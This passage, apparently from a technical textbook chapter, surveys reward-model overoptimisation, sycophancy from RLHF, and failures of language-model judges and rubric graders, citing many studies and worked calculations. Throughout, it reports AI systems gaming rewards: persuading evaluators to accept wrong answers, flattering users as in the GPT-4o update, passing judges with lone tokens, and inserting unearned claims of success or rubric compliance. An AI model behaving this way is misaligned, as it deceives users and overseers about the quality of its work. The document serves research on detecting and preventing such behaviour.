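This is the logistic function of the difference in scores. Equal scores give a 50% chance, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%.

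Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' choices as probable as possible. Suppose A's score is 1 higher than B's. If a rater picks A, training widens the gap slightly. If a rater picks B, to which the model gave a lower probability, training narrows the gap by 2.7 times as much. When 73% of raters pick A, these changes cancel out and the gap stays at 1.

The formula treats disagreement between raters as random. If two people each independently pick A 73% of the time, they will agree 61% of the time. This is within the 60–75% range that Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) give as typical for human raters in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*.

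Raters may prefer the worse answer, and the reward model may predict their preferences wrongly. Collecting more comparisons from the same raters reduces the reward model's prediction errors but not the raters' own mistakes.

### The rise and fall of the true score

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, isolated the reward model's errors by replacing human raters with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters and treating its scores as the truth. The gold model compared 100,000 pairs of answers and always picked the one it scored higher. They then trained much smaller reward models on 90% of these choices, optimised a policy against each, and scored the resulting answers with the gold model.

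The gold score first rose and then fell, while the small model's score kept rising. If *d* is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the improvement in the gold score closely followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

where RL stands for reinforcement learning. The constants α and β depend on the method and the reward model. Roughly, α sets the early gain and β sets how quickly errors eat into it.

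If α is 0.8 and β is 0.16 for best-of-*n*, the slope of the first curve, α − 2β*d*, reaches zero at *d* = α/(2β) = 2.5. The KL divergence there is *d*² = 6.25, which corresponds to choosing from about 1,400 answers. The table uses the formula for best-of-*n* divergence given earlier.

| Answers to choose from | *d* | Improvement in true score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 16 | 1.35 | 0.79 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 0.94 |
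| 1,400 | 2.50 | 1.00 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.93 |
| 1 billion | 4.44 | 0.40 |

Scores are in standard deviations of the gold score. Overoptimisation is slow here because the divergence grows only with the logarithm of *n*. Raising *n* from 1,400 answers to 60,000 loses 7% of the improvement. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula using data up to *n* = 1,000, and it still fitted when they ran an experiment up to 60,000.

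Reinforcement learning isn't slowed in this way. Its improvement peaks where log *d* = α/β − 1. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.2, it peaks at about 1.5 when *d* ≈ 7.4 and returns to zero at *d* ≈ 20. Whatever the constants, the improvement returns to zero at *e*, or about 2.7, times the distance at which it peaks. Without a penalty, the KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so *d* grew roughly in proportion to training time. If the curve holds that far, a model trained for about 2.7 times as long as it takes to reach the peak ends up no better than it started.

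As with the graders discussed earlier, random errors alone would not normally produce a peak. If quality and independent noise follow normal distributions with the same spread, every two points gained on the proxy bring one point of real improvement. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those in the comparisons. For example, if longer answers were usually better among those the raters saw, a reward model could learn that length is good in general, and the policy would then write far too much. Gao and colleagues had seen optimised policies do this in other experiments.

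Larger reward models had a smaller β, so the true score fell more slowly. More comparisons also helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 were hardly better than chance. Using four times as many new comparisons helped substantially, while repeating the same ones four times made no difference. A KL penalty worked no better than stopping early, although Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their training settings.

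### What later experiments changed

These results came from GPT-3 models, which are now very old, but the basic pattern has reappeared with newer ones. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) describes the same rise and fall with Meta's OPT models. Some newer methods skip the separate reward model and train the policy directly on the comparisons. According to *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), the reinforcement learning formula also fits these methods, with GPT-4's verdicts as the measure of true quality. Overoptimisation evidently persists without a separate reward model, because the policy still has to generalise from a limited set of comparisons.

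Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for how the peak depends on the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. They used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and trained reward models of up to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The peak true score rose roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If the gain were exactly proportional to that quantity, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would raise it by only about 40%.

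Their theory also suggests that the KL limit, which sets how far to optimise, should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so doubling the comparisons justifies raising the limit by only about 0.7. The same pattern appeared, slightly less clearly, when they randomly reversed a third of the labels. A plain logarithm fitted some of the results about as well, so the exact formula is less certain than the diminishing returns. Aouad and colleagues tested only best-of-*n* and a calculated reweighting of existing answers, and did not use human raters or train a policy.

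A reward model's accuracy, like a grader's false-positive rate, can change as the policy changes. The reward models that Coste and colleagues trained predicted 60–75% of unseen preferences correctly, but that figure applies only to ordinary answers. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) cites several studies that distinguish this accuracy from usefulness in training, and it measures a reward model by the quality of the policy trained on it.

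### Ensembles and fresh comparisons

One way to catch a reward model's errors is to train several and compare their scores. Coste and colleagues trained five on the same comparisons, changing only the random starting values of the new final layer and the order of the data. They tried three ways of combining the scores: the average, the lowest score, and the average minus a penalty for how much the scores differed.

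Suppose all five models give an honest answer a score of 1. One of them gives a trick answer 6, and the other four give it 0. The trick's average is 1.2, so it beats the honest answer. Its lowest score is 0, so it loses under the second rule. The third rule subtracts half the variance of the scores, which lowers the trick's score to about −1.7.

In a set-up like Gao and colleagues', but with 25% of the labels deliberately reversed, best-of-*n* with up to 12,500 answers led to overoptimisation under averaging but not under the two cautious rules. In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules reduced overoptimisation, but preventing it also required a small KL penalty. With a single reward model, preventing it required a penalty twenty times as large, which noticeably lowered the final score.

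Five models trained on the same data can share mistakes, though. Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that ensembles worked better when their members also had separate pretraining, the long first stage of learning from text. Even then, some reward hacking survived because every member made similar errors. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) gives a mathematical reason. As an ensemble grows, independent errors cancel and the policy approaches the one that is best for the members' average score, so it inherits any bias in that average.

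Another remedy is to collect new comparisons during training, on the answers that the policy now writes, and retrain the reward model. This resembles the correction that AlphaGo Zero's value network got from new games. Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit from their curve. If *k* rounds each cover a distance of *d*/*k*, the total improvement is

$$d(\alpha - \beta \log d + \beta \log k)$$

so the extra gain is β*d* log *k*. In the reinforcement learning example, splitting the distance of 7.4 into four rounds would add about 2 to the improvement of 1.5. That is a calculation and probably an optimistic one. It assumes that every new reward model has the same α and β as the first, and the formula has to break down if the rounds become very short. Raters may also find it harder to choose between two answers as both get better.

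### When raters accept wrong answers

After training, a developer can ask new raters to compare the old and new models. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, recommends such checks because a high reward-model score is not enough. They can reveal that the reward model's scores don't match what people like, but they won't reveal a mistake that the new raters also make.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) looked for such mistakes using tasks with known answers. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Evaluators had three minutes to decide whether the choice was right, and earned more if they judged correctly. In the other, evaluators had ten minutes to judge a Python program and could run their own tests.

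For the reading task, the researchers trained one model with a reward model based on votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare chatbots, and another with a reward model based on people's judgements of similar arguments. For programming, they had too few human ratings to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs for passing the two easiest tests. The results of those tests matched evaluators' verdicts almost as well as the evaluators matched one another.

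| Task and reward | Rise in answers approved | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Reading, judgements of arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The share of correct answers barely changed. Evaluators said the trained reading models argued more consistently and invented more convincing evidence. The wrong programs had become harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators wrote. Evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so they hadn't become lazy.

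Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems in the original paper's code. In the reading task, the training software cut the passages so short that the policy could not work out the answers to about 86–88% of the questions. The reward models were not given the passages at all, so they could not determine whether an answer was right. In the programming task, about a third of the problem descriptions were also cut off.

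Chandna and colleagues reran the version with Chatbot Arena votes, using a newer model and giving both it and the reward model the full passages. As the reward rose, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they kept the newer model but cut the passages again, accuracy stayed near chance as the reward rose, whereas it had fallen in the original experiment. They did not repeat the human evaluations or rerun the other two versions. The original paper's first author told them that the reward models were deliberately given only part of the text, because human judges in earlier research had not seen the full text either.

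The original evaluators did accept more wrong answers, but the experiment is weak evidence that ordinary RLHF has this effect. It is better evidence about what happens when neither the policy nor the reward has information about which answers are correct, because training can then only make answers more persuasive. The same could happen in normal training if a question is too hard for the model and the raters can't check the answer.

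### The flattering GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that flattered users excessively. It also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. Researchers use the term sycophancy for this tendency to tell users what they want to hear. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later.

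OpenAI explained the problem in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. Together with other changes, this weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". User feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers, so it probably made the problem worse. OpenAI did not measure how much each change contributed, and thought ChatGPT's memory of past conversations might have played a part in some cases.

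Testing did not stop OpenAI from releasing the sycophantic model. Some expert testers reported that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy, and its standard evaluations looked good. A small trial suggested that users liked the new model. Such trials measured users' approval through thumbs-up ratings, preferences between answers and patterns of use, and the model had been trained partly on users' approval. OpenAI trusted the trial over the testers and later called that the wrong decision.

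In its earlier statement *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. The feedback button records only a user's first reaction, but a user can enjoy a flattering answer and regret following it a week later.

### Votes on a public leaderboard

Chatbot Arena has also put pressure on developers to please people quickly. A visitor enters a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for one. The site uses the Bradley–Terry formula to turn the votes into a score for each model. A high ranking is good publicity, so developers have a reason to aim for it.

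Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the site let some companies test many versions privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 before releasing its Llama 4 models. This is best-of-*n* applied to whole models instead of answers, and some of the gain is luck. To show this, the researchers entered two identical copies of one model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points. If those are ordinary 95% margins, picking the best of 27 identical copies would add about 20 points to the score by chance.

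Developers can also train a model to suit the voters. Singh and colleagues raised the share of Chatbot Arena data in a model's training from none to 70%. Its win rate on ArenaHard, an automated test that closely tracks the Arena leaderboard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but its performance on other tasks improved little. This kind of training can be legitimate, since a developer may want a model that suits people who ask such questions, but it means a higher leaderboard position can be poor evidence of greater ability. Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard.

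### How much flattery comes from ratings

Recent measurements only partly support the simple account that the GPT-4o episode suggests, in which people reward flattery and RLHF teaches models to supply it.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three sets of human comparisons. HH-RLHF contains choices that paid workers made for Anthropic, Chatbot Arena contains votes by ordinary users, and Community Alignment contains ratings from people in five countries. A language model graded how agreeable each answer was and whether the user's claim was valid. The table shows how much more often, in percentage points, raters chose the more agreeable answer than the less agreeable one.

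| Comparisons | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or personal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

Much of the overall preference for agreement is harmless, because agreeing with a valid claim isn't flattery. The 23.4-point figure for Chatbot Arena is troubling because voters there often favoured answers that went along with bad moral or personal judgements. Raters in Community Alignment slightly preferred answers that didn't. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that the difference comes partly from who the raters were and what the project asked them to do, so a developer can influence it. They also warn that a reward model trained mostly on valid claims may learn that agreement is good in general.

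*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three small open models, OLMo 3, Tülu 3 and SmolLM3, for sycophancy after each stage of training, using three measures. Most of the sycophancy was already there after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. Training on preferences then raised it in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. The largest later increase was in OLMo 3, which went from siding with the user's stated opinion 82% of the time to 94% during a final stage in which the rewards came from automatic checks instead of preferences.

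These results don't fully rule out human ratings as a cause of sycophancy. Developers often use existing models to write the example answers, and if ratings had already made those models flattering, the new model could learn flattery by imitation. Yang and colleagues also tested only three model families, none of which used live thumbs-up votes like those in the GPT-4o update. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) argues instead that preference training can strengthen some kinds of sycophancy, and proposes a change to the training that prevents this. Both views can be right if the effect depends on the particular ratings.

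Commercial models do not seem to be getting steadily more sycophantic. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, sent the same 60 opening messages to 102 models from 17 companies and found no upward trend. The models were still flattering. In a related experiment with 1,500 people, a typical chatbot gave 63% more arguments for what the user was already inclined to do than against it.

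Conlon and Schwardmann then instructed a chatbot to flatter even more. Users found it less useful and less enjoyable, and were somewhat less willing to use it again. Ratings from these users would have discouraged the extra flattery. People apparently like some validation but dislike too much. Similarly, in *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), readers responded well to an excited tone but not to an obsequious one.

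### Where a rating is close to the target

The failures described so far mostly involve raters judging something they couldn't see, such as whether a program works or whether advice will turn out well. Raters miss much less when they judge taste and tone. If a developer wants a poem that a reader enjoys, the reader's honest opinion is very nearly the target. Someone who asks for a friendlier email can tell whether the new version is friendlier, and no answer key would do better. Even a thumbs-down is informative, since OpenAI notes that it usually means something went wrong.

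When raters disagree about whether a sum is correct, one of them has made a mistake, but when they disagree about a joke, both may be right about what they find funny. The Bradley–Terry formula doesn't distinguish mistakes from differences in taste. Suppose that 73% of people always prefer short answers and 27% always prefer long ones. The reward model gives short answers a lead of 1, just as it would if every rater chose them 73% of the time, and a policy that optimises this score hard will write short answers for everyone. A developer can avoid this by training on each user's own preferences, but the model may then agree with users too readily. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues put a profile of the user just before the question, 14 models wrongly agreed with users about 7 percentage points more often.

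Even perfect raters would not make the reward model perfect. In the experiment by Gao and colleagues, the gold model was right by definition, yet policies still overoptimised against the reward models trained to imitate it. For taste and tone, developers can keep correcting the reward model by asking people to rate the policy's latest answers. But when raters can't tell whether an answer is right, they mostly make the same mistakes when asked again.

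## Language models as judges and rubric graders

A reward model needs thousands of human comparisons before it can score anything, but a language-model judge needs only written instructions. Judges differ in what they have to go on besides the answer itself:

- A reference-free judge gets the question and the answer, and nothing to check the answer against. It typically returns a score between 0 and 1, and the developer may count 0.5 or more as a pass.
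- A reference-based judge also gets the correct answer and decides whether the two match. A match usually earns a reward of 1, and anything else earns 0.
- A rubric grader marks each criterion in a rubric, and a formula combines the marks into one reward.

The reference-free judge has the hardest job, since it has to work out the truth by itself.

### A model trained on its own verdicts

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, tested what happens when a model trains on verdicts about its own answers that are made without reference answers. The main experiment used the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3 4B and GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. In each round, the model wrote four answers to each of 128 questions and then graded them. When it accepted one answer to a question and rejected another, training made the accepted answer more likely and the rejected one less likely.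 A separate program checked the final answers against the answer key, but the model never received its results.

Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low by making the model answer in a terse format with its reasoning mode switched off. These are the results on 1,319 test questions:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Answers the judge accepted | 71.6% | 93.8% |
| Answers that were correct | 20.9% | 20.2% |
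| Wrong answers the judge accepted (one run) | 65.1% | 90.6% |

The model's arithmetic mistakes had become more convincing. The wrong answers that passed were shorter than before and neatly laid out. A developer who looked only at the judge's grades would have concluded that the model had become excellent at arithmetic.

Zhou also ran the same training with rewards based on the answer key instead of the judge's verdicts. Accuracy rose by about 3 points, and the judge did not become noticeably more lenient towards the model's answers, so the problem came from rewarding the judge's verdicts rather than from the training method.

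### How large the gap can get

If *a* is the model's accuracy, the judge's pass rate *p* is

$$p = a \times \text{TPR} + (1 - a) \times \text{FPR}$$

where TPR and FPR are the judge's true-positive and false-positive rates. Subtracting *a* from both sides gives the gap between the pass rate and the truth:

$$p - a = (1 - a) \times \text{FPR} - a \times (1 - \text{TPR})$$

Before training, the judge accepted 65.1% of wrong answers (its false positive rate, or FPR) and 96.4% of correct ones, so the gap was 0.791 × 0.651 − 0.209 × 0.036, or about 0.51. Training widens the gap by raising the FPR. The gap is at most 1 − *a*, because the FPR cannot exceed 1 and the subtracted term can only reduce the gap.

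This bound follows from the fact that no more than 100% of answers can pass, so no experiment could violate it, although Zhou calls it falsifiable. But an experiment can test whether training leaves accuracy roughly unchanged. If it does, a developer can use the accuracy before training to calculate the largest possible gap.

| Model and task | Accuracy before training | Largest possible gap | Gap after training |
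|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, terse answers | 0.209 | 0.791 | 0.735 |
| Qwen3 8B, terse answers | 0.320 | 0.680 | 0.620 |
| Qwen3 4B, step-by-step reasoning | 0.836 | 0.164 | 0.086 |
| Qwen3 4B, factual questions (TruthfulQA) | 0.893 | 0.107 | −0.041 |

The effect was small on tasks the model usually got right. This is only partly reassuring, because developers most want training to help on tasks a model usually gets wrong.

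The evidence also comes from small models, with at most 14 billion parameters, and the results varied between runs. When Zhou repeated the experiment with Google's Gemma 3 12B, the pass rate rose by 16 to 21 points in three of five runs, with no gain in accuracy, and did not rise in the other two.

Selecting the output a judge rates highest can create the same gap without any training. Zhou had Qwen3 1.7B write sixteen programs for each of 120 coding problems and judge them itself. For a single program, the model's pass rate exceeded the true success rate by 20 percentage points. For the program the model rated highest of the sixteen, the gap was 59 points, although the true success rate rose only from 27% to 29%.

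### Panels of judges

One remedy is to accept an answer only if several judges all accept it. Zhou tried this with judge models from three families. The table shows the share of the trained model's wrong answers that each judge accepted in one run, and the share that all the judges would have accepted if their errors had been independent.

| Judge | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
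| Qwen3 4B | 65% | 91% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 76% | 92% |
| All three, if independent | 24% | 47% |
| All three, measured | 44% | 55% |

The average over three runs was worse, at 65% after training, partly because the judges tend to make the same mistakes. None of them has the correct answer, so they all respond to how plausible an answer looks.

Suppose that half of all wrong answers look convincing, and that each of three judges accepts 90% of those and 10% of the rest. Each judge then accepts half of all wrong answers. If their errors were unrelated, all three would accept only 12.5% of wrong answers, but because the same answers tend to fool them, all three accept 36.5%. If training then makes every wrong answer convincing, that figure rises to 73%. Requiring only a majority of the judges to accept would let even more wrong answers through.

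Shared mistakes are only part of the explanation. After training, each judge accepted wrong answers so often that nearly half would have got through even if the judges had made their mistakes independently. Although the model had trained only on Qwen's verdicts, its errors also got past Llama and Gemma more often than before.

Using the panel's verdict as the reward did not help either. The share of wrong answers that all three judges accepted rose from 41% to 73%. For a larger Qwen judge that was not used in the training, the share accepted rose from 56% to 85%.

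### Judges that answer first

Zhou next told the judge to solve each problem itself and to reject the model's answer if it was unsure. On a sample of 128 questions, the judge still accepted 71.9% of the trained model's wrong answers. Zhou then made the judge write down its own answer before comparing, and counted the model's answer as accepted only if the two matched. False acceptance fell to 1.2%, even though the judge could see the model's answer throughout.

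In a sample that small, 1.2% is about one answer. But the rate was also about 1% on the full test set when the judge solved the problems without seeing the model's answers. The judge still accepted 97% of the correct answers.

A judge that reaches its own answer independently can accept a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake, so its false-positive rate cannot exceed its own error rate, which was about 7% here. The judge that was merely told to solve the problem accepted wrong answers at ten times that rate, so it cannot have been working independently. Zhou calls this anchoring, meaning that the displayed answer pulls the judge's own solution towards it.

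Some of the improvement may come from extra room to work, which would help any judge. In the Gemma experiment, the judge that solved problems first could write up to 2,048 tokens with its reasoning switched on, while the ordinary judge could write only 256.

The method was also used as a reward during training, where the judge accepted none of roughly 380 wrong answers. The reward was no longer misleading, but the model's accuracy at mathematics stayed about the same.

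Answering first works only if the judge can solve the problem. On the coding problems, it reduced the gap from 0.38 to 0.23 for an 8-billion-parameter judge. For the 1.7-billion-parameter judge, it increased the gap from 0.59 to 0.64, because most of its own solutions were wrong. Zhou's arithmetic experiment suited the method because the judge solved 93% of the problems. The same model answered only about 20% correctly as the policy, presumably because it had to answer without reasoning. The method also needs a final answer that a program can match, which rules out essays and most advice.

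### Judges with a reference answer

*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports that language model judges can accept replies with no answer in them, such as a lone symbol or an opening phrase like "Thought process:", even when they are given the correct answer. That should make their job much easier, since they only have to compare.

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, found that models learn these tricks in training. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics with a rule-based answer matcher, which sometimes rejects correct answers in an unusual format. The trained model averaged 55.0% on six benchmarks. When a small language model rechecked the rejected answers during training, the average rose to 57.3%. The researchers then fine-tuned that small model to be a more accurate judge. When they trained Qwen2.5-7B with the fine-tuned judge, it learned to exploit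 the judge, and even its best checkpoint averaged only 55.6%.

In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) argue that the more accurate judge did worse because the effect of a trick depends on how often the policy produces it as well as how often the judge accepts it. Multiplying these two rates by the batch size gives the number of undeserved rewards a trick will earn per batch at the start of training. If a trick appears in 2% of answers and the judge accepts it 60% of the time, it earns about three rewards in a batch of 256. A trick that the judge accepts 90% of the time but that appears in only 0.5% of answers earns about one.

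To test this, they planted fourteen kinds of trick in the data used to prepare a small model, then trained it against seven judges. The model exploited its judge in 12 of the 36 main runs. In all 12, it first exploited the trick with the highest product. Ranking the tricks by the judge's acceptance rate alone would have predicted the first trick in only six.

This experiment included both judges that Huang and colleagues had compared. The fine-tuned judge was more accurate on ordinary answers (97.9% versus 93.3%), but it accepted a lone "{" as an answer on 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the original. The model exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs on hard questions and the original judge in one.

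Exploitation occurred only on hard questions. When a model rarely gets a question right, a trick may earn the only reward in its group, and GRPO then reinforces it strongly. Without the planted examples, the tricks were so rare that none became common within 300 steps. In runs by Huang and colleagues, however, a model found such tricks unaided, so a short test might miss the danger.

### How a rubric becomes a score

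Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, call a rubric atomic when each criterion is a yes-or-no question, which is the usual form in training. If *w* is the weight of a criterion, and *g* is 1 when the grader decides that the criterion holds and 0 otherwise, a common formula for the reward is

$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k > 0} w_k\, g_k + \sum_{w_k < 0} |w_k|\,(1 - g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

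Things an answer should contain get positive weights, and things it should avoid get negative ones. The result is always between 0 and 1.

Suppose someone describes symptoms of a heart attack. The rubric gives 3 points for telling them to call an ambulance, 1 point each for five pieces of general advice, and −2 for recommending a needless test. Totals can range from −2 to 8, and the grader rescales them to run from 0 to 1. An answer that says only "call an ambulance" scores (3 + 2)/10, or 0.5. An answer that gives all five pieces of general advice but doesn't mention an ambulance scores (5 + 2)/10, or 0.7.

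*Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) also describes an alternative in which the judge reads the whole rubric and gives a single overall score. The judge can then treat the missing ambulance as decisive, but the developer can no longer see how the judge weighed the criteria.

### Rubric training in medicine and science

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, separated errors by the grader from omissions in the rubric. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and scientific questions, using either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as the grader. They compared both graders with a panel of stronger models that took no part in the training (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6). GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of scientific ones, while GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92% in both fields.

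Every 25 steps, the researchers took the criteria for which the model had newly earned credit and calculated the share, by weight, that all three panel members rejected.

| Grader used in training | Field | Undeserved share of new credit |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Medicine | rose from 39% to 65% |
| Weak | Science | rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | Medicine | stayed between 15% and 21% |
| Strong | Science | stayed between 19% and 28% |

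With the weak grader, the training reward kept climbing after the panel's scores had levelled off. On the separate HealthBench test, the model trained with it peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The model trained with the strong grader was still improving at the end. Plesner and colleagues found little benefit in using better graders in short runs, but here the weak grader's disadvantage grew with training.

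The weak grader made about seven times as many mistakes as the other, but both made the same kinds in similar proportions. They gave full credit to answers that met only part of a criterion, read claims into answers that didn't make them, or accepted material on roughly the right topic.

A better grader cannot make up for what a rubric leaves out. The panel of three judges compared answers from the medical model trained under the strong grader with answers from the untrained one. The judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they didn't. Training raised completeness by 1.07 points on a seven-point scale but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

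About 90% of the rubric weight rewarded answers for including something, and under 9% rewarded them for being correct or leaving something out. A rubric writer can list the facts an answer should mention, but not every false or irrelevant claim it might add. The trained model wrote longer answers with more claims, including more incorrect ones.

This explanation fits the results, but the researchers did not test it by changing the rubrics. They also ran each main set-up only once, and the panel may miss the same flaws as the graders.

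*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes more of the problem to adding up the points. It trained Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics and scored it on HealthBench in two ways. On the detailed rubrics, the model's score rose from 26.6 to 32.1. On criteria that doctors had agreed on, which mostly ask whether the answer gets the main decision right, it fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When told "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the doctors' criteria.

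The reward had encouraged this from the start. When the researchers edited the untrained model's answers, naming one more medical item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the key advice lowered it by only 0.9, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it.

Their remedy groups related criteria and awards the points for a group only if the answer meets all of them and avoids a stated failure, such as delaying urgent care. This raised the score on the doctors' criteria from 26.0 to 36.8 without reducing the detailed score. The new score was still far below the untrained model's 54.1, so adding up the points caused at most part of the drop.

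### Length, tone and self-praise

Judges can also prefer an answer for reasons unrelated to its quality. In their survey *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*, Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on 150 examples in which length, formatting or a confident tone might mislead the judge about which answer was better. Adding a rubric raised DeepSeek-V3.2's accuracy from 36% to 75% and GPT-4o-mini's from 37% to 64%. The other seven models also improved.

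The test had only 50 examples of each bias, so small differences between models mean little. It also used fixed answers, whereas a policy in training can learn to exploit whatever bias remains. The best score with a rubric was 84%.

The wording of a judge's instructions can matter as much as the choice of judge. In Zhou's coding experiment, Llama 3.1 8B rejected too many programs when given a strict instruction. With a lenient one, the pass rate it gave the programs it selected was 72 percentage points above their true success rate. Tuning the instructions on a few examples can also make a judge look more reliable than it is. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a judge that agreed with human labels on 80% of the 15 cases its developers had used for tuning, but on 51.9% of the full set of 54.

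Some policies learn to praise their own work. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes training a model to imitate computer systems, for example by predicting what a terminal will display after a command. The model began to insert phrases such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated" into its predictions and to repeat key terms from the judge's instructions. Both habits raised its score without making the predictions more accurate.

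*OPD Before RL* (2026) describes similar behaviour under rubric training, where a model's answers increasingly included claims to have met the rubric even when the required derivation or explanation was missing. By step 600, all eight answers got full marks on 41% of questions, so the rubric scores no longer distinguished them. The researchers regraded suspicious answers with a judge that had to quote the supporting text for each criterion. To study how such habits start, Wang, Hao and colleagues planted known biases in a judge so they could identify when a policy began to exploit each one (*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, 2026).

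### Changing the rubric during training

A policy trained on a fixed rubric has plenty of time to find a shortcut to satisfying each criterion. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) removed a random 30% or 50% of the criteria at each training step, removing the same criteria for every answer to a question so that the scores stayed comparable. They trained with GPT-4o-mini as the grader and checked the results with Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs about 20 times as much per token.

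When an 8-billion-parameter model was trained with the full rubric, its score on scientific questions, as graded by Claude, fell 21.5 points from its peak by the end of training. Removing half the criteria reduced the drop to 16.4 points and raised the average score late in training from 50.4 to 57.4. The gain on medical questions was only 2 points. Peak scores hardly differed, so removing criteria mainly slowed the decline, and a developer who knew when to stop training would have less need to do it.

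Mahmoud and colleagues propose a way to decide when to stop training without using stronger judges. They show the model the rubric, have it write answers, and measure how much less likely it is to write the same answers without the rubric. This difference shrinks as the model learns to meet the rubric's criteria. In all four main runs, it was smallest within 100 steps of the point where the panel's scores peaked. With the weak grader, the training reward did not indicate when that peak had been reached.

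*Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to write short stories using a rubric curriculum, which began with one criterion and added another every 100 steps. The newest criterion carried half the weight, and the earlier ones shared the rest. A frozen copy of the starting model compared the stories in pairs, and each story's reward depended on how many of the others it beat. The researchers chose 100 steps because, when they trained on a single criterion, overall story quality peaked at about that point and then fell.

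Three professional annotators preferred the curriculum-trained 4-billion-parameter model's stories to the original model's 70.5% of the time. Their preferences are better evidence than another model's opinion, but they don't compare the curriculum with a fixed rubric, so the researchers used language models for that comparison. On one writing benchmark, GPT-5.2, Claude 4.5 Opus and DeepSeek V3.2 each chose the curriculum model over the original more often than they chose a fixed-rubric model over the original. On another, where GPT-5.2 was the only judge, the curriculum model beat the original in 73.9% of comparisons, and the fixed-rubric model beat it in 57.5%.

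Most of that difference came from comparing stories in pairs. Pairwise comparison alone reached 69.6%, while the curriculum alone reached 55.7%. On medical questions, most of the difference came from the curriculum, which improved the score by 13.4% on its own, compared with 14.6% for the full method and 8.3% for a fixed rubric. Motwani and colleagues suggest that medical criteria are easier to mark one answer at a time, so comparing answers adds less.

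All of these methods depend on the quality of their criteria. *RubricArmor* (2026) proposes repairing defects in a rubric before training starts, and this step could be combined with any of the methods.

### Combining judges with fixed rules

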